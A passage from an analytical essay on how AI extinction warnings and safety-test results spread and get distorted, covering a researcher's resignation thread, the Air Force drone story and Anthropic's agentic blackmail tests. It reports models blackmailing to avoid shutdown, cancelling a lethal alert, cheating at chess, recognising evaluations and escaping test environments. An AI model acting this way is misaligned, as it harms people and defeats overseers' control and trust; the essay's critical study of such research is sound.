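| News | 2,254 | 898 | Neutral on average, the least positive | 31.5% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | Positive on average | 12.7% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | Among the two most positive | 11.6% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | Among the two most positive | 7.1% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | Fairly neutral, with the widest range | 6.2% |

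TikTok videos were more positive than Reddit posts, which were similarly short, and as positive as YouTube videos, which were about fourteen times as long, so tone did not follow length. TikTok videos and Reddit posts were the least likely to mention risks. Only 3 percent of TikTok videos and 6 percent of Reddit posts mentioned risks to the human side of healthcare. About 76 percent of YouTube videos raised problems with the quality of information, such as false answers, and 62 percent raised risks to individuals.

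On this evidence, the problem with short formats is that they leave risks out. This is partly because a long video has more room to mention them. Another reason is that journalists and research institutions produce much of the longer material, while ordinary users produce most of what appears on TikTok and Reddit. The subject may also favour optimism, because people like to share recipes or exercise plans from a chatbot. The risk labels were also imperfect. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 items and found that when the language model reported a type of risk, it was right about 72 percent of the time.

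Studies involving X give a gloomier picture of short posts. *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (2025) classifies 45 percent of X posts about generative AI and libraries as negative and 36 percent as neutral. *Cross-Platform Framing of AI Ethics* (2025) finds more extreme language on Twitter than on Reddit, both positive and negative, and attributes the difference partly to Twitter's short, fast posts. But the two platforms also differ in their users, moderation and voting systems, and the sample was tiny, reported as 300 posts per platform in one place and 200 in another. The study is weak evidence even about Twitter, and it covers AI ethics in general, not catastrophe specifically.

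Long conversations can also contain plenty of pessimism about existential risk from AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. They used several language models to break each guest's statements about the effects of AI into conclusions and supporting premises. Of 1,943 conclusions, 209 (about 11 percent) concerned existential risk. Among those, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The 11 percent is not directly comparable with the 2 percent from YouTube and TikTok, because the podcast's host chooses the guests and the study counted conclusions rather than videos.

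The interviews also show why optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree, which a short clip is likely to leave out. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments and found that about 40 percent of the basic disagreements were over causes and effects and 26 percent over forecasts, with only 19 percent over present facts and 11 percent over values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

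A typical conclusion in the interviews rested on five premises. Pessimists gave an average of 5.9 and optimists 5.5. Even with hours to talk, guests left at least one premise unstated in about three quarters of their arguments. A thirty-second clip may keep the conclusion that AI will kill everyone, or that the fear is nonsense, but omit the forecast it depends on. A viewer could then mistake a dispute about the speed of progress for one between people who care about human survival and people who don't.

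There is little sign that gloomy predictions reach especially large audiences. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) finds that YouTube videos about creative and entertaining uses of AI tended to have more views, likes and comments, while technical and future-oriented videos tended to come from channels with fewer subscribers. These are correlations, and a popular entertainer would probably attract viewers whatever the subject. The frightening food videos that Shin and Chaudhary studied on TikTok had fewer views than others, although angry posts had an advantage in ranking experiments on Twitter.

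None of these studies separates the effect of length from those of topic, creator and platform. Together, they do not support the broad claim that short-form commentary amplifies alarm about AI. Extinction takes up a small share of the videos that Free Systems collected, TikTok videos about AI in health are unusually cheerful, and the evidence on reach suggests, if anything, that predictions of doom have less reach than other content. It is still possible that shortening a warning about extinction makes it more alarming. To test that, researchers would need to have the same speaker make the same argument at different lengths on one platform and randomly assign viewers to each version.

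Outside researchers can't easily run such a test inside a real feed, because the platforms control which version each viewer would see and hold the records of who watched to the end. TikTok's service for researchers does not provide the videos themselves (*Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception*, 2026), and a fault in the service ended Zhou and colleagues' collection of TikTok videos four months early.

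## The Coxon thread of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced in a seven-post thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to the technology blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. That is roughly four times the 40 million views that videos on existential risk probably had in Free Systems' whole sample from YouTube and TikTok, although the platforms count views differently.

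### What Coxon claimed

Coxon mainly used the thread to accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take by itself.

He wrote much less about how AI could kill everyone. In one post he predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources, but he did not explain how extinction would follow or give a probability.

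Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. Taken literally, the end-of-decade claim is about those people's opinions, so it is true if they believe it, even if they are wrong about AI. The word "could" also leaves room for a very low probability.

Coxon saw some hope in the Hugging Face breach, which he thought had made it easier for American labs to agree to slow down together. But he thought preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. In the thread's last post, he asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

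The next day, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon narrowed the accusation. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Stanciuc also points out that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. Someone can consistently think the race is irresponsible before any company has broken a rule. But readers who took the thread as a report of misconduct at Anthropic misunderstood what Coxon knew.

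### Colleagues' replies

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied 83 minutes after the first post. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to get one. The reply had 37.2 million views when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced it two days later.

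Hubinger gave a probability, which Coxon had not, but for a different period. Coxon's date was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over those ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4 percent. Hubinger may not think it is spread evenly, so nobody can derive his estimate for 2030 from what he wrote. In the summary of an otherwise careful article, paddo soon confused the two periods, writing that Hubinger had put the chance of extinction at over 10 percent "this decade".

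Other insiders agreed in more general terms. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (Fortune, 2026). Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that this was a time for extreme caution. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board on 9 September, was more specific. Christiano expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die". Christiano gave no date and did not predict extinction.

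These replies are good evidence that senior people at both companies take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of how many do, since Hubinger wrote "we" without polling anyone. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Someone could sign that letter without thinking extinction at all likely.

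Hubinger's reply struck many people as either a public-relations blunder or a calculated attempt to make Anthropic's product sound powerful before the company went public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) rejects both readings, because prominent people had been giving similar figures for years. Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The article attributes much of the shock to people interpreting such numbers differently. Inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but few people outside would board an aircraft if the manufacturer's head of safety gave the same figure for a crash.

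### Television, politicians and Anthropic's chief executive

The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared on X, and he began a round of media appearances the same day. Anderson Cooper interviewed him on television, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Colleagues who never covered AI asked Emily Forlini, a technology reporter, what to do about the apocalypse.

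Politicians from opposing parties responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. Lichtenberg reports that in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. None of the earlier resignations had drawn such a quick response from both sides. However, Sanders was already campaigning for a pause before Coxon resigned, and the thread gave his campaign publicity.

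Anthropic's official response was conventional. The company told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Huamani (2026) noted for the Associated Press that it had also recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, while it was preparing to sell shares and trying to stay ahead of OpenAI and Chinese companies.

On 12 September its chief executive went much further, calling on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to slow the rate at which it improves AI's capabilities. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet through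 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

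The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They agreed about the danger, but less about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concludes that Amodei accepted Coxon's premise and then restated the argument that had made him leave, which is that a careful company has to stay in the race.

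Amodei's competitors welcomed the essay. In a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators too. He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. The July letter had also used the language of pacing, so Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing of these announcements more than their content. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk also responded favourably, and asks why the companies should be trusted to police themselves. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei called for a slowdown.

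On 14 September Donald Trump rejected calls for guardrails and criticised Amodei by name (Phillips, 2026, *Trump unloads on tech titans pushing for slowdown on emerging industry*). Two days later David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also argued that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and is not a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On that view, Hubinger's 10 percent is partly a forecast of how people will behave, and should change if their behavior does.

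### From "could" to a deadline

As the claim spread, coverage gave more prominence to the date and less to the qualifications. By 11 September the celebrity news site TMZ had published *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026), and told readers that Coxon was revealing how much time they had left. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, kept the word "could" but presented what Coxon had reported about other people as his own claim. That was not unreasonable, because Coxon seems to have adopted the claim in interviews. Marcus describes him telling Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years.

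An editorial opposing Coxon, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), opened with an invented quotation in which he said that AI "can" kill us all by the end of the decade, then gave his real sentence a few lines later. It compared him to Paul Ehrlich, who in 1970 predicted famines that never came, and argued that so many failed prophecies of doom are a reason to ignore this one. Past failures are a reason to ask for evidence, but they are little help in judging whether a forecast of human extinction could ever be right, since nobody would be left to record a correct one.

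The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, considers catastrophic risks worth investigating but sees no basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science. Davila Montenegro argues that a forecast must first define the event, because evidence that AI could carry out a major cyberattack does not give the probability of extinction. It must then show that dangerous systems will exist by the predicted date, that people will deploy them, and that the systems will defeat the safeguards and kill everyone. Multiplying guesses for each step can mislead, because if one safeguard fails, others may be more likely to fail too. A forecaster should also say which observations would change the estimate. Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply were too short to do any of this.

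### What critics said

The most useful criticism came from Marcus (2026), whose *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* separates what Coxon was in a position to know from what he was not. Marcus accepts that Coxon, having worked at both companies, could testify to what people there commonly think, and Hubinger's reply corroborated Coxon's account. Marcus also agrees that the companies are guilty of hubris, and finds it terrifying that people continue to build something they consider so dangerous.

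But knowing how to train models does not make someone an expert on how wars are fought or how societies survive disasters, and a prediction of extinction depends on both. Marcus asks the reader to grant several things that he doubts or expects only later: that machines want to take over, are superintelligent, and cannot be unplugged. Even then, someone has to explain how they would kill every human. Marcus says he has never seen a sophisticated answer. The best-known attempt is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he finds its explanation of this step unconvincing.

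This is a strong objection to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone by 2030. It is weaker against existential risk as a whole, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it doesn't counter the charge of recklessness. A defender could also reply that people can expect a much more capable opponent to win without knowing exactly how. That explains why the details are missing, but it doesn't show when AI would kill everyone or how likely that is.

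Marcus also argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that the technology is immensely powerful and fund more of it. He may be right, but investors had many other reasons to fund those companies, and a warning's effect on investment does not bear on whether the warning is true.

Several journalists complained that Coxon had disclosed nothing. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg pointed out that he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini wanted emails, examples or proposals that regulators could act on, and thought that without them the thread would cause more anxiety than change. She was a little unfair about proposals, since Coxon had mentioned agreements between labs and a temporary ban, but she was right about the evidence. Apart from the Hugging Face breach,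 which was already public, the thread offered no document or incident that would settle the matter for an outsider who doubted that the companies were acting irresponsibly.

The technology writer Nathan Hamiel was harsher. His *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) called the extinction claim preposterous and blamed the atmosphere inside the labs. Worry shared among colleagues is weaker evidence than worry shared among strangers, because colleagues have heard the same arguments, so the insult contains a fair point. Agreement among sceptics who read one another is weaker evidence for the same reason.

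The experts therefore disagreed with each other, rather than calmly reassuring a frightened public. The head of a research team gave the most alarming figure, and Marcus, who has spent decades studying intelligence and AI, wrote one of the most prominent rebuttals, so anyone who wanted to defer to the experts would have had to choose between them.

### False statements about Coxon

Some of Coxon's opponents attacked him instead of his claims, and several of the attacks were false. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, said he was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon said he had spent four months at Anthropic, after more than two years at OpenAI. Marcus thought Coxon was wrong about extinction but defended him on this point, suggesting that the error may have come from an inaccurate AI-written profile. He also found people calling Coxon an entry-level employee,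 which was absurd given his time at OpenAI, and a Democratic operative, without real evidence.

Bremmer's reply had only about 20,000 views when *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced it, but the mistake also circulated elsewhere. Even paddo, who rejected the figure of six weeks, repeated a report that Coxon had joined Anthropic in July, which would mean he stayed about two months. But Coxon told Axios that shares vest after six months and that he left two months short of that, which fits a stay of four months.

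His supporters exaggerated as well. Coxon left before receiving any shares in Anthropic, and Forlini treated this as a defence against the accusation that he was profiting from the company he criticised. But Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry. People also shared a remark attributed to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, describing the thread as "outlandish", but paddo could not find an original source for it.

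Coxon had denied working with outside organisations, but Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that a public-relations firm booked his interviews.

### Why this thread travelled so far

People inside AI companies had warned the public before. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, writing that the world was in peril. Their warnings differed somewhat from Coxon's. The line from Leike that Lichtenberg and paddo both quote is about company priorities, not death. Sharma blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI or bioweapons, as Gizmodo reported at the time. Lichtenberg nevertheless calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, and paddo describes all three as the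 same warning.

| Warning | Views on X | Support from colleagues | Majority against data centres | After AI agents escaped a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Silence, according to paddo | No | No |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | Silence, according to paddo | Just forming | No |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | No single count | More than 1,100 signatures | Yes | Yes |
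| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million | Hubinger, Marks, Benton and others | Yes | Yes |

Insider status alone cannot explain the difference. Leike was more senior than Coxon, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, was far better known than either.

Paddo's explanation is that colleagues publicly backed Coxon, which turned one person's opinion into a disclosure about two companies. The speed and prominence of Hubinger's reply fit this explanation. But a post that is already spreading attracts more replies, so the thread's reach could partly account for the agreement. Hourly view counts from before and after Hubinger's reply would help separate the two effects. The July letter also counts against Paddo's explanation, because it had far more support from insiders but did not set off a comparable political response.

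Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of Americans in one survey opposed building them quickly, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. People already angry with AI companies may well have been more willing to believe the companies were reckless. But worrying about electricity bills is very different from worrying about extinction, and the public mood was similar when the July letter appeared.

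Recent incidents probably helped too. Forlini argues that the Hugging Face breach gave people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. But the staff letter also came after an incident, in which two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment.

The letter shared most of the conditions that supposedly made Coxon's thread successful, but it lacked a named person giving up a job, a blunt sentence about everybody dying, and a series of television interviews. Any of these might explain the thread's greater success. Prepared publicity is especially easy to overlook, although paddo points out that people who resign with a message ordinarily give a newspaper the story in advance.

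Chance is the hardest explanation to rule out. In an informational cascade, a few early choices can decide what thousands of later people do, so two equally good posts may end up with very different audiences. Coxon's post had about one repost per thousand views, while Sharma's had about five per thousand in its first 48 hours. The comparison is rough, because posts usually become less relevant to the average viewer as they spread beyond their first audience. It still suggests that Coxon's thread owed its reach more to the feed, replies and news coverage than to readers being unusually eager to share it.

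Coxon's thread shows that a claim about extinction can reach a mass audience, and that the alarming version of a claim can start with specialists. One case can't show how often either happens or which cause mattered most. To find that out, researchers would have to collect warnings before knowing which would spread widely, including the many that almost nobody sees.

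## How test results and incidents change as they are retold

Coxon's thread mostly reported what his colleagues believed, and outsiders could check that only by asking them. A test result or an incident is usually documented in writing, so anyone can compare a later version with the original. People who retell it may invent something, such as an event, or omit a condition that changes the meaning of the rest. A fair summary also omits a lot, but nothing that would surprise someone who then read the original.

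### A drone that killed nobody

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's two-day air combat conference in London in May 2023. The society's written summary, published on 26 May, covered his talk in three paragraphs, and Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* reproduces the important part. According to the summary, Hamilton described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each strike. The operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

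The story is a good illustration of a badly chosen goal. If each site is worth one point and the operator forbids three of ten strikes, the drone scores seven points instead of ten. A penalty for killing the operator doesn't lower the drone's score for destroying the communications tower.

Few people noticed the summary until 31 May, when social media users began posting screenshots of it, often without mentioning that the events took place in a simulation. Vice published an article the next day that drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4. Its headline kept the words "Simulated Test" and put "Kills" in quotation marks. A tweet reproduced in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) told the story in five short sentences without mentioning a simulation, although the attached screenshot did.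 SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* lists headlines from the Balkans that stated without qualification that a drone had killed its operator.

The Air Force soon told Insider that it had never run such a simulation. On 2 June the society updated its summary with a notice in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke". He said he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but no evidence for the claim remained after its only source withdrew it.

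Headlines that left out the simulation presented an imaginary death as real. But journalists who mentioned the simulation also repeated a false claim, because no simulation had taken place. That claim was already in the society's summary, so comparing Vice's headline with the summary would have revealed no serious error. Insider learned more by asking the Air Force.

Several news organisations reported the correction within a day or so, but Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found that people went on sharing the original story after Hamilton's clarification. Sandboxx concludes that most people ignored the correction, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many saw each version.

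### Blackmail in an invented office

The blackmail story began with a safety test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it and that the same engineer was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* included two details that later versions often left out. The model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and when Anthropic allowed it more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

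On 20 June Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* describes a version in which Claude controlled an email account and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at the end of the day. It blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs.

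| Model | Developer | Runs that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 12% |

*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the first five rates and calls DeepSeek's 79 percent the lowest. Live Science gives the 12 percent rate for Llama 4, which blackmailed the executive about an eighth as often as the worst two models. Leaving out Llama 4 makes the models look almost uniform.

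Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other options. They also suspected that presenting the affair and the shutdown together had nudged the models to use both pieces of information. But the models misbehaved more often when they treated the situation as real than when they treated it as a test, so the artificial setting did not simply inflate the rates. Written instructions not to endanger people reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

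The 96 percent rate applies to models already in the test situation. Estimating how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use requires multiplying that rate by how often such situations arise, which the experiment did not measure. If one conversation in ten million resembled the test, there would be roughly one case of blackmail per ten million conversations.

*Anthropic finds* (Çelebi, 2025), an article on the technology site Dataconomy, soon misreported the figure, probably by accident. It said that 96 percent of top AI models had chosen blackmail. The study tested 16 models, and 96 percent was the share of runs in which each of two of them chose blackmail.

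Omission was more common. Fox 29's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, did not mention that the test was a simulation, although the article acknowledged that models might behave differently in the real world. Some omissions began with people close to the research. In May Aengus Lynch, whose LinkedIn profile described him as an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that "we see blackmail across all frontier models", whatever goals they are given. That sentence left out the fact that the researchers had removed the alternatives to blackmail.

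### From "blackmail" to "murder"

The best-known retelling of the experiment is a video by Drew Spartz, who runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety. He told an audience of content creators in Berkeley that it had flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that he took the word from a detail buried in Anthropic's paper.

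In the test behind that detail, an executive was trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, which set off an emergency alert. The model could cancel alerts, an ability meant for cases such as drills, and its instructions explicitly prohibited misusing it. Most of the models would cancel the alert when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived" and even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

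Spartz therefore did not invent the term "murder". Anthropic itself later described scenarios meant to make a model "attempt a murder", in a passage of its Claude Haiku 4.5 report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The word fairly describes what the model did within the story, but viewers also need to know that the executive was fictional and nobody died, which a title with that word may not convey.

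The 10 million views are weaker evidence than they seem that the word "murder" drew viewers. Unlike Upworthy's editors with their headlines, Spartz did not show the two titles to random groups of viewers, so YouTube might have recommended the video more widely for some other reason. The result also seems to conflict with Upworthy's finding that words expressing fear slightly reduced clicks. Perhaps "murder" attracts people because it suggests a crime story more than a warning, but one video isn't enough to tell.

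### When the good news loses its conditions

Reassuring results can also lose their conditions when they are retold. In 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in this test. The heise online article *Anthropic finds answer* summarised the announcement by saying that the problem "is now considered solved".

Anthropic claimed less than that. It wrote that aligning highly intelligent models remains unsolved, and that its checks cannot rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own. It had also found that training a model on situations very similar to the blackmail test could nearly eliminate blackmail in that test without making the model behave well elsewhere. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations.

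A perfect score can also mean that a model has recognised the test. In the report that Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being evaluated. The company did not trust those results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. A score of zero percent in an invented office is no better a guide to how a model will behave in a real one than the earlier 96 percent was.

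The explanation for the blackmail also became simpler in the retelling. On X, Anthropic blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". In its blog post, it said the behaviour came mainly from the model's initial training on large amounts of text, and that later safety training, mostly on ordinary chat, failed to discourage it when the model acted as an agent.

### Does the research invite misreading?

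In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the research on AI scheming encourages people to read too much into it. If so, journalists and YouTubers do not deserve all the blame. Scheming means an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want it to have. The twelve researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, compared studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

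A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people concluded that she had combined the words to make a new meaning. Researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often apes would produce apt combinations by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, one of whose longest "sentences" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace discovered that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

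Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one popular story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out bots, and pretended to be blind. A *New York Times* article about how AI could destroy humanity included the story. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which could not browse the web.

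Their complaint about missing comparisons matters more for interpreting rates. In one study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to cheat, although the moves might just have been bad. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the cheating claim for OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games.

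They also suspect that menacing stories make ordinary confusion look sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down, it may waver between the two instructions, and headline writers can describe this as a refusal to die. The same wavering would not frighten people if the model were choosing which of two desserts to recommend.

Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of the blackmail experiment is partly unfair. They write that Anthropic's researchers "admit" in supplementary materials that the scenario blocked other ways to reach the goal, but Anthropic had disclosed this prominently enough for the BBC and Nolan to report it in their first articles. Summerfield and colleagues are right, however, on the broader point that the scenario reveals little about how often models would behave this way in less contrived settings.

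A defender of such experiments can reply that a single case, however contrived the setting, refutes a company's claim that its model never blackmails anyone. Summerfield and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply and answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. One bad call does not show whether the player cheated or made a mistake. Both arguments can be right, because one case can prove that a behavior is possible without showing how likely it is. People misuse such a case when they quote it as a measure of that likelihood.

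Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI changes faster than chimpanzees do, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish before they have run every control. But they think the field puts too much weight on speed, and point out that none of the main studies they discuss had yet been peer reviewed. They also warn that worried researchers in a close-knit community may be too ready to see rogue behaviour. Publicity is another incentive. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind well-known results on AI models cheating at chess and resisting shutdown, aims to inform policymakers and the public and lists coverage of its work in *Time* and on the BBC, though this doesn't make its results wrong.

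Researchers disagree most sharply about using words for human mental states to describe models. Summerfield and colleagues object to saying that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming", because a model can play many characters and may have no identity of its own. They compare the model to an actor playing a gangster. But describing the gangster still requires saying what he wants, and the character may be what matters to a chatbot's user. Reports would also be much harder to follow without such words.

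The wording may influence readers less than either side assumes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans several pages of neutral articles about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". The difference had little or no immediate effect on most of the opinions measured. Articles warning of catastrophe, given to another group, made readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. This suggests that a text's claims matter more than whether it describes software as thinking. However, Hou and colleagues did not test words such as "murder", which change the act that readers imagine.

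Summerfield and colleagues say they want stronger evidence about scheming because they take the risk seriously. They do not conclude that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

### Who was writing on Moltbook

Unlike Nim's trainers, who prompted him without realising it, many of the people prompting AI agents on Moltbook knew what they were doing. Moltbook, which became famous in early 2026, resembles Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post and humans are supposed to watch. An owner connects a language model to OpenClaw, free software that lets it use tools such as email and a browser, and then registers the agent on the site.

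In some posts, agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion, discussed hiding their conversations from humans and, in the words of one headline, threatened a "total purge" of humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen in some time. Elon Musk shared Karpathy's comment and, according to The Daily Dot, presented the site as an early sign of machine intelligence surpassing human thought.

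The most alarming evidence was soon discredited. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reports that Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Stewart works for a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, so he had no obvious wish to play those risks down. A human also wrote one of the posts that Karpathy had highlighted, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics*. A Wired reporter found it easy to pose as an agent with help from ChatGPT (Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*).

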